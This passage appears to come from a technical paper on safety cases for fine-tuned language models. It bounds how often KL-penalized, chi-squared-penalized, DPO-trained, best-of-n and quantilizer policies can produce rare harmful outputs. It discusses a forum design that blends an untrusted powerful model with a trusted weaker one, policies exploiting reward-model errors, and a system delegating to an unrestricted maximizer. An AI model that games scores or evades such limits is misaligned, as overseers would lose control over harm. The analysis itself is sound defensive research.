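In the running example, with Λ equal to 1, a system that answers a million queries a day produces at most about three harmful outputs a day if it is an exact tilt. If the evaluator knows only that its divergence is at most 0.125 nats, the bound is about 14,500 a day.

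The slack in Hoeffding's lemma explains little of the gap. Replacing the lemma's limit with the exact maximum from Harrison and Manurangsi lowers the worst case from 1.45% to 1.44% at Λ = 1, from 0.27 to 0.21 at Λ = 5, and from 0.92 to 0.53 at Λ = 10.

The two bounds are almost equal for common events. An exact tilt with Λ = 1 can raise a base probability of 38% to at most 62.5%, while a KL limit of 0.125 nats allows 62.8%. From a base probability of 1%, the tilt can reach at most 2.7%, while the KL limit allows 9.2%. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure for a widespread fault such as sycophancy, but a poor one for a harm that the base policy almost never produces.

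At low temperatures Λ²/8 can be far above the real divergence, so using it in the comparison would make the KL bound look weaker than it is. The earlier pass/fail example, with a 10% pass rate and a temperature of 0.05, has a tighter limit. Λ²/8 is 50 nats there, but no output becomes more than ten times as likely, so the divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The worst-case harm rate for an arbitrary policy within 2.30 nats is 0.20. The density ratio limits the tilted policy's harm rate to 10 in a million, about 20,000 times lower.

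The KL bound is sometimes the tighter one. With scores from 0 to 1 and a temperature of 0.04, exp(Λ) × p is far above 1, but if the evaluator measures a divergence of 0.125 nats, the KL bound shows that the harm rate is at most 1.45%. The last column of the table shows where the two bounds are equal. At a divergence of 0.125 nats, the range gives the tighter bound only if Λ is below 9.6, which for scores from 0 to 1 means a temperature above 0.104. Both bounds hold for an exact tilt, so an evaluator who knows both Λ and the divergence can use the smaller bound.

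### Where the advantage comes from

KL divergence weights each log density ratio by the output's new probability, so a distribution can use all the divergence that a KL limit allows to make H more likely. Raising the probability of a rare harm from p to q requires roughly q ln(q/p) nats. For example, raising it ten-thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 1%, requires about 0.09 nats.

A tilt with a small Λ cannot use its allowed divergence this way. In the running example, even the objective that increases harm the most produces a tilt whose divergence is only about one millionth of a nat, 1/125,000 of the limit in the table. To approach that limit of 0.125 nats, an objective has to shift probability between common outputs, which adds to the divergence without making any harmful output more than e times as likely.

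It might seem that the exponential form of the tilt is what provides the protection. It provides none, because nearly every distribution has that form for some objective. Let Q be any distribution that gives positive probability to every output that P can produce, and to no others. Define the objective

$$r(x)=\beta\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Then P(x) exp(r(x)/β) equals Q(x), so the constant Z is 1 and Q is the exact optimum for this objective at temperature β. This works for any β, since β cancels.

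*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used training method based on this identity. The method, DPO, learns from human comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. It substitutes β times the log density ratio for the score in the formula that predicts people's choices, and then adjusts the policy until the predictions fit the data.

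A DPO-trained policy is thus always the exact optimum for its own implied objective, but the temperature alone does not determine Λ. The loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the preferred response's implied score rises further above the other's, so the loss function does not cap the range of implied scores. A developer who sets β to 0.1 and assumes scores between 0 and 1 would compute Λ = 10, but the implied scores may span a much wider range.

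*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes a related distinction for its method, which learns from rankings of responses by several verifiers. At every point in training, the policy is optimal for the objective implied by its current density ratios. That objective changes with the policy, so this optimality does not show that training has maximized any fixed verifier's score.

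In a safety case, the claim that the policy is optimal for a KL-penalized objective is therefore empty unless the case also identifies the objective and limits its range. One could compute the range of the implied objective from the density ratios, but a limit on those ratios already bounds the harm, so describing the policy as a tilt adds nothing to the argument.

The worst distribution within a KL limit is itself a tilt. Its density ratio takes one value on H and a lower value everywhere else, so its implied objective simply rewards harm. The required range-to-temperature ratio is the increase in the log-odds of H,

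$$\Lambda_K=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where q is the worst-case harm rate for the limit K. For 0.125 nats this is 9.6. At temperature 1, harmful outputs would have to score 9.6 points above all others, and the running example allows a difference of only 1. At the temperatures of 0.04 and below that are common in published training runs, a range of 1 no longer rules this distribution out.

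Limits on other averages of the density ratio fall between these two cases. Aigner-Horev and colleagues study divergences that weight large density ratios more heavily than KL does. One of them is half the average, under P, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1, a version of the chi-squared divergence. If this is at most ρ, the worst-case harm rate is

$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

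or 1 if the formula exceeds 1. For a tilt with Λ = 1, 2ρ is at most cosh²(1/2) − 1, or 0.272. (The average of the squared density ratio is largest when the objective takes only its two extreme values, and a short calculation gives cosh²(Λ/2).) With p equal to one in a million, the harm rate is then at most 520 in a million. That is about 28 times lower than the KL bound and 190 times higher than the bound from the range.

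If the base policy's probability of harm, p, falls by a factor of a million, the bound from the range falls by the same factor, the chi-squared bound by a factor of about a thousand, and the KL bound by a factor of less than three. Evaluators should therefore measure more than the KL divergence when they can, for instance how often large density ratios occur.

### A proposal to limit impact through KL divergence

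In 2024, a contributor to an AI alignment forum proposed using a KL limit as a safety mechanism. At each step, the design blends the next-output probabilities of a powerful model of unknown safety with those of a weaker, trusted model. It gives the powerful model as much influence as possible while keeping the blend's divergence from the trusted model below a set limit. The post compares this with a quantilizer, with a divergence budget replacing the fraction of outputs to sample from. The change matters for safety because a quantilizer caps the density ratio of every output, while the budget caps only the average logarithm of that ratio.

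The post itself points out the main weakness by deriving a worst-case probability of catastrophe of about K/ln(1/p), the approximation given above, where K is the KL limit and p is the trusted model's own probability of catastrophe. It concludes that security measures that work against the weaker model may fail against the stronger one.

At small limits, the exact worst-case harm rate grows roughly linearly with the KL limit. With a base harm rate of one in a million, doubling the limit from 0.125 to 0.25 nats raises the worst-case harm rate from 1.45% to 2.7%. According to the post, the benefit may grow only with the square root of the limit, in which case quadrupling the limit would double the performance gain while roughly quadrupling the possible harm. Smaller limits would therefore allow less harm per unit of performance gained, but the harm rate they permit is still far above the base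 rate.

A commenter objected that the penalty for making a rare disaster likely is too small. If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, making the stabbing certain requires a KL divergence of only the logarithm of a trillion, or 27.6 nats. Much smaller limits are still dangerous, since even 1 nat allows a stabbing probability of up to 4.3%.

The commenter suggested restricting the powerful model to the most likely actions that make up 98% of the trusted model's probability. They argued that if the trusted model has at most a 1% chance of a lethal action, the powerful model could never take one. This works when the harmless actions are individually more likely than the lethal ones. It fails if the trusted model spreads its probability over a hundred equally likely actions, one of them lethal, because the lethal action may then be among the allowed actions. Complete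 responses from a language model are usually closer to this second case, since even an ordinary paragraph has a tiny probability.

The forum post also describes a doctor who asks which of two drugs to give a patient. If the trusted model considers both equally likely to be right, selecting one with certainty requires a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A KL limit that allows this useful choice also allows a harm rate of 6.8% when the base rate is one in a million. With the same base rate, an exact tilt with Λ = 5 would have a harm rate of at most 150 in a million. It would choose the higher-scoring drug 99.3% of the time if the two drugs had the highest and lowest scores and all other answers were negligibly rare.

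## Allowing for a policy that is only nearly optimal

The bound of exp(Λ) × p holds for the exact tilt, which no real training run reaches exactly. At best, a developer can show that the trained policy nearly maximizes the KL-penalized objective. The amount by which it falls short of the maximum is the optimality gap, ε. For a rare harm, even a small gap can loosen the bound several hundredfold.

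### The gap identity

The derivation of the exponential tilt rewrote the objective J(Q) as β ln Z − β KL(Q‖T). The tilt itself attains β ln Z, so the optimality gap of any policy Q is

$$\varepsilon=J(T)-J(Q)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,T).$$

In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) uses the same identity for sequences of decisions and traces it to papers from 2017 and 2020. Liu interprets learning an ε-optimal policy as equivalent to learning the optimal distribution to within ε/β nats.

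Before any training, the policy is the base distribution, which has a gap of β KL(P‖T). Hoeffding's lemma bounds this gap by βΛ²/8, which is 0.125 in the running example. If the base distribution's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap is 0.041, and training that reduces it to 0.01 has achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement.

### The worst case within a given gap

A developer who certifies a gap of at most ε has shown that Q lies within ε/β nats of T. The largest possible harm rate is therefore the KL worst case from the previous section, with T(H) as the starting rate in place of p:

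$$d\big(Q(H)\,\|\,T(H)\big)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

If T(H) is unknown, its upper bound exp(Λ) × p can replace it, because a higher starting rate only raises the worst case. The table uses this substitution for the running example, where the temperature is 1 and the exact bound is 2.7 in a million.

| Optimality gap ε | Largest harm rate | Multiple of the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
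| 0.000001 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 |
| 0.00001 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 |
| 0.0001 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 101 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 670 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 4,900 |

With a gap of 0.01, a system that answers a million queries a day could produce about 1,800 harmful outputs daily instead of three.

The policy that attains this multiplies the probability of every harmful output under T by 670 and reduces the probability of every harmless output by 0.18%, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The worst case for the exact tilt is an objective that scores harmful outputs 1 and all others 0. Under that objective, a developer would see the new policy's expected score rise to 0.0018, well above the tilt's 0.0000027, with a divergence from the base of only 0.012 nats.

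How the objective scores harm makes little difference once the policy is allowed an optimality gap of 0.01. If the objective gives every harmful output the lowest score and every other output the highest, the exact tilt has a harm rate of 0.37 in a million, but a policy with this gap can still have a rate of 1.4 in a thousand. The best and worst objectives differ in harm by a factor of 7.4 under exact optimization and by a factor of 1.3 with this gap.

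How small would the gap have to be? For a rare harm, raising the rate from T(H) to c times T(H) uses about

$$T(H)\,(c\ln c-c+1)$$

nats. For c = 2 the bracket is 2 ln 2 − 1, or 0.39, so keeping harm within twice T(H) requires ε/β of at most about 0.39 T(H). In the running example, that is a gap of one in a million. Keeping harm within 10% of T(H) requires a gap about 80 times smaller still. Roughly speaking, the developer must certify the gap to the size of the harm probability itself.

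Testing alone will rarely achieve this. The policy that doubles T(H) nearly matches T everywhere else, so telling the two apart from sampled responses alone would take millions of samples. A certificate at this level has to come from an argument about the optimizer or from a direct limit on the density ratio.

Two features of ordinary training make the problem worse. First, developers usually average the objective over prompts, so the gap is also an average. A policy could be exactly optimal on 999 prompts in a thousand, with the whole gap of 0.01 coming from the remaining one, where the divergence would be 10 nats. The harm rate could reach 82% on that prompt, although the average over all prompts would stay below the 1.8 in a thousand given above.

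Low temperature also weakens the guarantee. At β = 0.04, a gap of 0.01 in the objective corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.25 nats from the exact tilt. With pass/fail scoring and a base pass rate of 10%, the exact tilt's harm rate is at most 0.001%, but a policy with this gap could have a harm rate as high as 3.5%.

### How many samples a small gap takes

The objective itself often has to be learned from data, and several papers from 2026 work out how many samples a given gap then requires. In the simplest setting, a learner has n responses drawn from the base distribution, each with a noisy measurement of a score between 0 and 1. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the best achievable gap up to logarithmic factors. Let S be the number of prompts, A the number of possible responses and C the largest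 density ratio of the exact tilt. The gap is about

$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\ \text{ if } n\ge\frac{SAC}{\beta^2},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\ \text{ with fewer samples.}$$

In the first regime, reducing the gap from 0.01 to 0.000001 takes 10,000 times as many samples. At the slower rate, which also applies when there is no KL penalty, it would take 100 million times as many. A harm guarantee always needs the first regime, because ε/β must be near the harm probability, which is far below 1.

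In the running example, C is at most e. For a single prompt, a gap small enough to keep harm within twice T(H) then takes about 2.6 million samples per possible response, leaving aside constants and logarithms. (The paper proves that no method does better only for temperatures below about 0.36, so this figure is an upper estimate at temperature 1.)

Counting samples per response is impractical for a language model, which has more possible responses than anyone could try. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that fit a reward model from a known class. Its bounds replace the count of responses with the logarithm of the size of that class and a measure of how well the data cover the optimal policy. The paper also shows that the fast rate arises because the gap is bounded by a squared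 error. If a policy is the exact tilt of an estimated objective, its gap is at most the average squared error of the estimate divided by β, where the average is taken under a policy that lies between the true tilt and the learned one. Halving the error in the scores therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

Sequences of decisions cost more. For a problem with M combinations of situation and action and an effective length of L steps, Liu shows that the required number of samples is about

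$$\frac{ML^3}{\varepsilon\max(\varepsilon,\beta)}$$

if the learner can query a simulator at will, and that for small enough gaps no method does better. The best earlier rate for small gaps had L⁵. Liu also simulated a small problem with 40 steps, and the gap fell first as one over the square root of the sample size and later as one over the sample size, as the theory predicts.

With stored data instead of a simulator, the known rates are worse. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) analyse Q-learning in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. Q-learning updates its estimate of each action's long-term value one observation at a time. Their plain version reaches the 1/ε rate, but the bound contains a factor of exp(L(L + 1)/β). For L = 10 steps and temperature β = 1, that factor is e¹¹⁰. A pessimistic version, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, replaces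 the exponential factor with L⁷.

The policies in such papers are usually much safer than their gaps suggest, so these sample sizes are less discouraging than they look. The learner estimates the scores and outputs the exact tilt of its estimates. Errors in the estimates create a gap relative to the true objective, but the basic harm bound still applies because it doesn't depend on the scores being correct. Suppose every estimated score is within 0.1 of the true one. At temperature 1, Hoeffding's lemma then limits the gap to 0.005, and an arbitrary policy with that gap could at worst produce about 1,000 harmful outputs in a million. But the errors can shift the log-odds of harm by at most 0.2, so the limit for the learner's policy is 3.3 in a million. If the learner clips its estimates to the range from 0 to 1, the limit is 2.7 in a million.

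The online algorithm of Ji and colleagues, which adds a bonus to the scores of little-tried actions, clips its estimates in this way. Its harm rate therefore stays within 2.7 in a million from the first round, when its gap may still be large. The bonus pushes the rate towards that limit, because harmful outputs are rare and an untried output keeps the top score. The offline algorithm in the other paper by Ji and colleagues instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which gives an output missing from the data a score of −1. If all the other outputs have estimated scores of at least 0, the probability of an unseen harmful output falls to at most 0.37 times its base rate.

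The gap-based bound is therefore needed when optimization is incomplete, because the network stopped training early, settled at another optimum or cannot represent the tilt. The gap alone does not show which kind of error produced it.

### Other measures of error

Whether a policy Q that is close to the tilted policy T must also be safe depends on how we measure closeness. The table compares four measures of the distance between Q and T when T(H) is 2.7 in a million. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and T give to the same event. The chi-squared divergence here is the average under T of the squared difference between Q/T and 1.

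| Measure of error | Largest harm rate if the error is 0.01 | Error at which harm can double |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute log ratio, over all outputs | 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL divergence | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total variation distance | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

If ln(Q/T) is at most δ for every output, then Q(H) is at most exp(δ) times T(H), however rare the harm. A total variation error of τ instead adds to the bound, giving T(H) + τ, so an error of 1% far exceeds a harm rate of a few in a million. At an error of 0.01, the chi-squared and KL divergences give bounds between these two. But under total variation, chi-squared or KL, an error of about T(H) or less is enough to let the harm rate double. Only the uniform bound on the log ratio can rule out doubling when the error is large compared with T(H).

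Converting one measure into another can make a harm bound much looser. For a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality, the standard link between KL divergence and total variation, gives a total variation distance of at most 0.071. The resulting harm bound is 7.1%, about 39 times looser than the bound derived directly from the KL divergence.

When the scores are wrong, a natural measure is the uniform error, which is the largest difference between the model's score and the true score on any output. Hong and colleagues use it to study reward models that cannot represent the true objective, an error that more data does not remove. If the uniform error is at most ζ, the log ratio between the policy tilted by the model's scores and the policy tilted by the true scores is at most 2ζ/β in absolute value, so the error multiplies the harm bound by at most e^(2ζ/β).

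A uniform limit that fails now and then leads to a mixture of the two kinds of bound. Ji and colleagues use an inequality from 2019 in their proof that few samples leave a large gap. In the present notation it becomes

$$Q(H)\le e^{\gamma}\,T(H)+Q\!\left(\ln\frac{Q}{T}>\gamma\right)$$

for any threshold γ. To prove it, split H into outputs whose log ratio is at most γ and all the rest. With γ = 1, the first term in the running example is 7.4 in a million. The second term is the probability that Q produces an output beyond the threshold, and for the worst-case policy above it is 1.8 in a thousand. An evaluator who wants to use this inequality has to show that such exceptions are about as rare as the harm itself.

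### A chi-squared penalty

A developer can also change the penalty. Replace the KL term with half of the chi-squared divergence from the base, so that training maximizes

$$J_\chi(Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[(u-1)^2\right],\qquad u=\frac{Q}{P}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each density ratio to zero, and allowing for the fact that a ratio cannot be negative, gives the optimum

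$$u^*(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;1+\frac{r(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. If λ were below the lowest score, every density ratio would exceed 1, which is impossible because they average 1 under the base. So λ is at least the lowest score, and

$$u^*(x)\le1+\Lambda.$$

The largest ratio grows linearly with the range-to-temperature ratio, whereas under a KL penalty it can grow exponentially. In the running example, the exact optimum has a harm rate of at most 2 in a million instead of 2.7 in a million.

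The more important change is in what happens near the optimum. J_χ is a quadratic function of the density ratios. Its first-order change when moving from u* to any other valid u is zero or negative, because u* is the maximum. The second-order term remains, so a policy with gap ε satisfies

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[(u-u^*)^2\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

The added harm is the average of u − u* over H under the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of p times the average of (u − u*)². Hence

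$$Q(H)\le(1+\Lambda)\,p+\sqrt{\frac{2p\,\varepsilon}{\beta}}.$$

For a gap of 0.01 in the running example, the second term is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and the total is 143 in a million. The KL penalty allows 1,800 in a million for the same gap. The improvement comes from the factor p under the square root, whereas the KL worst case depends on p only through a logarithm.

This remedy is only partial, because keeping harm within twice the exact bound still requires a gap of at most (1 + Λ)²pβ/2. Here that is two in a million, only about twice what the KL penalty allows.

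At low temperatures the difference is much larger. With β = 0.04 and scores from 0 to 1, exp(Λ) × p is 72,000, which is useless as a bound because a harm rate can't exceed 1. The chi-squared optimum has a harm rate of at most 26 in a million, and an optimality gap of 0.01 adds at most 707 in a million. At β = 0.001, these two terms rise to 0.1% and 0.45%, so the bound is still informative.

It is better to compare the penalties at equal performance than at equal β, because at equal β the chi-squared penalty usually permits less selection. If the base passes a verifier 10% of the time, the KL penalty reaches a 90% pass rate at β = 0.23 and the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.11. The two exact optima are then the same policy, in which each passing output is nine times as likely as under the base. A gap of 0.01 allows a harm rate of 0.76% with the KL penalty and 0.043% with the chi-squared penalty,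 which is about 18 times lower, though performance at the optimum is the same.

### Chi-squared penalties in preference learning

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for this penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, on the grounds that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model fitted to limited data. Their definition of the chi-squared divergence includes the factor of one half, so their penalty with coefficient β is the same as the one above.

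χPO modifies DPO by representing each score as β times the sum of the density ratio and its logarithm, rather than β times the logarithm alone. This amounts to applying the chi-squared and KL penalties together. The KL penalty is included because the optimum under a chi-squared penalty alone can give some outputs zero probability, and the scores of those outputs then can't be recovered from the policy.

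Huang and colleagues prove that, under the combined penalty, the largest density ratio at the optimum is of order 1 + R/β when scores range from 0 to R. With a KL penalty alone, it can be of order exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the largest ratio u satisfies u + ln u ≤ 1 + Λ, so it is at most 1.56 in the running example. The same bound on added harm from a gap holds, because the extra KL term only makes the objective fall faster away from its maximum.

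Their main theorem bounds how far the learned policy's true expected score can fall below that of any other policy π. When β is well chosen, the bound is roughly proportional to √(C_π/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C_π is the average density ratio of π to the base, taken under π. The learned policy therefore competes with every policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. DPO has no such guarantee, because its error can depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

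In an example from the paper, one response has a base probability of one half and a true score of 0.5. Two rare responses, one good (true score 1) and one bad (true score 0), each have a base probability of 1/(2n). Everything else scores 0. With n = 10,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The fitted scores may then swap the two. If they do, DPO at a temperature of 1/(2 ln n), or 0.054, gives the bad response a probability of 50%, up from one in 20,000 under the base policy. At its recommended scale for β, here 0.01, χPO gives it about 0.24%. Raising DPO's temperature reduces this risk, but the policy then stays too close to the base to do well. A more elaborate construction in the paper rules out every choice of β for DPO.

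The theorem does not give a harm guarantee for rare events. If each harmful output lowers the true score by one point, an extra harm rate of one in a million lowers the average score by only about a millionth of a point. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of n, so resolving that difference would take on the order of a trillion comparisons. The theorem also assumes that human preferences follow a standard model of noisy choice (the Bradley–Terry model), that the policy class contains the optimum, and that the responses in the data came from the base. The cap on the density ratio is more useful for rare harms, and it needs none of these statistical assumptions.

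Later work partly restores the case for the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues show that a KL-penalized learner can reach the fast 1/ε rate with data that cover only the optimal policy, provided that it scores uncertain outputs pessimistically. They also prove that the learner needs this coverage. With a chi-squared penalty, it needs neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. Consistent with these results, the quality of coverage in simulations changed the gap under a KL penalty but made almost no difference under a chi-squared one. This does not contradict the findings of Huang and colleagues, because they measure the true score, while Zhao and colleagues measure each learner against its own penalized objective.

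*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a variant of DPO that also uses ratings. KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but the difference is small if the policy class does not allow large departures from the base. For a rare harm, that condition has to limit density ratios, because the average divergence can be small even when some density ratios are large.

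Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that the guarantee for χPO applies only if developers can compute the probabilities of responses under the models that wrote them. Developers often can't, because they train a small model on comparisons between responses from other companies' models. The cap on the density ratio still applies in that case, since it refers only to the base. Barla, Nevali and colleagues propose PEPO, which keeps the KL penalty, trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data, and favours responses to which all of them assign high probability. For finite sets of prompts and responses, they prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy PEPO is compared with. They also report improvements over DPO on models with 7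 to 34 billion parameters.

PEPO's analysis also restricts the models to those whose implied scores for any two responses to a prompt differ by at most 2R. PEPO combines the models by taking the lowest implied score for each response, after a shift for each model, so the combined scores also differ by at most 2R. The combined policy is therefore an exact tilt with Λ at most 2R/β. If R and β are both 1 and the base harm rate is one in a million, the combined policy's harm rate is at most 7.4 in a million. This bound holds however far each model is from its own training optimum, as long as the models satisfy the restriction and the system samples exactly from the combined policy.

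## Choosing a procedure that selects or trains the policy

A system can draw from the exact tilt without training. It then has no optimality gap, and the bound of exp(Λ) × p applies in full, but every answer takes extra computation. Other procedures take less computation per answer or require less information about the scores. Some of them also limit the density ratio, but the most common way of training language models does not.

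### Rejection sampling

The simplest exact method has three steps:

1. Draw an output x from the base distribution.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score.
3. If it fails, discard it and return to step 1.

Each round draws and accepts x with probability P(x) exp((r(x) − r_max)/β). This is proportional to T(x), so the accepted output follows the exact tilt. Adding up over all outputs gives the chance A that a round ends in acceptance, which is Z exp(−r_max/β). The expected number of draws is therefore

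$$\frac1A=\frac{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}{Z}=\max_x\frac{T(x)}{P(x)}.$$

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio the sequence-level coverage coefficient and uses it to measure how much computation the method needs. Rejection sampling takes 1.58 draws on average in the running example if the base distribution's scores are spread evenly, and 43 in the medical example at temperature 0.2.

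The cost also bounds the harm. A procedure that returns one of its own base samples can only return a harmful output if it has drawn one. By Wald's identity, the expected number of harmful draws is p times the expected number of draws, provided that the decision to stop depends only on the draws so far. Hence

$$\Pr(\text{harmful answer})\le p\times\mathbb{E}[\text{number of draws}].$$

If a system averages 1.58 draws on a prompt, its harm rate on that prompt is at most 1.58 in a million, however wrong its scores are.

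The sampler needs a value for r_max. If an operator sets it too high by M, the output distribution stays the same, but the expected number of draws per accepted output rises by a factor of exp(M/β). If the operator sets it too low, the sampler accepts every output that scores above that value. The accepted outputs then follow the exact tilt of the objective clipped at that value, so the harm bound still holds, with Λ computed from the clipped scores.

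Operators may also want to limit the number of draws, for example by having the system return a fresh base sample after ten rejections. With evenly spread scores, this happens about once in 22,000 queries. The harm rate is still at most p/A, because the harm rate of a base sample is already within that bound.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base and returns the one with the highest score. By the union bound, the chance that any of the n candidates is harmful is at most n × p, so

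$$Q(H)\le np.$$

This argument doesn't use the scores, so they may be wrong, unbounded or heavy-tailed. The selection rule may even be a language model that compares all the candidates at once. With four candidates and a base harm rate of one in a million, the harm rate is at most four in a million. With 100 candidates, it is at most 100 in a million, and a rule that always prefers harmful outputs nearly reaches that limit.

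The bound applies only if the system returns one of the candidates unchanged. If a judge merges two candidates into a new answer, or the model revises a draft after seeing its score, the final answer is no longer a base sample.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple form when no two outputs have the same score and each has a small probability. Let u be an output's rank under the base, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n has density ratio n uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging its logarithm under the new distribution gives

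$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\ln n-1+\frac1n.$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that the KL divergence of a best-of-N policy from its base policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. For four candidates, this bound is 0.64 nats. If the base policy's harm rate is one in a million, an evaluator who knew only that rate and the KL bound would have to allow for a harm rate of up to 6.3%, although choosing the best of four candidates guarantees at most four in a million.

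Best-of-n is also an exact tilt in this setting. Its density ratio, n uⁿ⁻¹, is proportional to exp((n − 1) ln u), so the implied objective is the logarithm of the rank u and the temperature is 1/(n − 1). This objective has no lower limit, so Λ is infinite and the bound exp(Λ) × p is useless. However, the density ratio is never larger than n.

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As the temperature β goes to zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows at a fixed temperature, it approaches the exact tilt of the original objective.

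Its density ratio has a bound that uses both n and Λ. The weight of every other candidate is at least exp(−Λ) times that of a top-scoring one, so the system picks a given top-scoring candidate with probability at most 1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−Λ)). Multiplying by the n chances to draw it gives

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\le\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Lambda}}.$$

Aminian and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the right-hand side bounds the KL divergence. The bound on the density ratio is more useful for rare harms. In the running example, it limits the harm rate to 1.9 in a million for four candidates and 2.3 in a million for ten, and it approaches 2.72 in a million as the number of candidates grows.

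Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the divergence of soft best-of-n never exceeds that of the tilt it approximates. Their proof does not need bounded scores, only a tilt with finite divergence. The largest density ratio behaves in the same way. If the tilt's largest ratio is C, then soft best-of-n's is at most C(1 − (1 − 1/C)ⁿ), which is below C for every n. (The chance of picking a given candidate is a convex function of the other candidates' weights, so it is greatest when each of those weights is either zero or the maximum.)

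Phan and colleagues also estimate the divergence from the candidates' weights alone. On average, their estimate is at least the true divergence of soft best-of-n and at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) above the divergence of the tilt. For a rare harm, the number of candidates gives a tighter bound. An estimate of 0.1 nats would allow a harm rate of 1.2%, while a system that draws 100 candidates cannot exceed 0.01%.

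Soft selection also helps with ordinary answer quality. Aminian and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter language model answer prompts from a safety dataset and a separate language model judge the answers. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the drop.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score, so its harm rate is at most p/q. Given the cutoff score, the system can draw base samples until one scores above it, which takes 1/q draws on average.

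Taylor's paper, as MIRI summarises it, proves that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep expected cost within a factor of 1/q of the base's for every possible cost. A strategy can meet this condition only if its density ratio to the base never exceeds 1/q, since otherwise a cost that falls entirely on an output with a higher ratio would break the limit. The highest expected score under that cap comes from giving the highest-scoring outputs 1/q times their base probability and working downwards until the probabilities add up to one, which is quantilization.

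The exact tilt is optimal under a constraint on KL divergence rather than on the largest density ratio, so a quantilizer with the same largest ratio achieves a higher mean score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilt at temperature 1 has a largest ratio of 1.58 and a mean score of 0.58. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio samples from the top 63% and has a mean score of 0.68, but its KL divergence is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.04 for the tilt. Best-of-four has a mean score of 0.80, while a quantilizer with the same harm bound samples from the top quarter and has a mean score of 0.875. The quantilizer is the better choice for someone whose only concern is a rare harm.

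Quantilization also limits the risk that a system will build an unrestricted maximizer and delegate the task to it. A system that accepts any sufficiently good action might choose to do this. A quantilizer can do so at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does.

According to MIRI, the result depends strongly on the base distribution, and quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Selection may then multiply the base distribution's losses by up to 1/q without preserving the gains that offset them.

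Repeated selection can also compound the risk. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of six steps, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely, so a harmful sequence with a base probability of one in a million can become certain. Ranking complete six-step sequences and sampling from the top 10% limits the factor to ten, but the system then has to draw and score whole sequences.

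Carey shows that the optimality result also depends on which errors are possible. It holds if the unknown part of the reward has an upper limit, so that outputs may be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If the unknown part has only a lower limit, either copying the base or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying the base gives any guarantee about total performance. The bound of p/q on a harm event is unaffected, because a harm event is a cost, so its effect on the reward has an upper limit.

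Carey tested approximate quantilizers on a simulated car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a score that could be gamed. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations. They beat reinforcement learning on true performance in all three tasks. Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations worked much better than imitating all of them for the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than full imitation in the other two tasks. A trained network only approximates the distribution of top-scoring demonstrations, so its density ratio is not guaranteed to stay at or below 1/q, and the experiments did not measure it.

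### Token-by-token sampling

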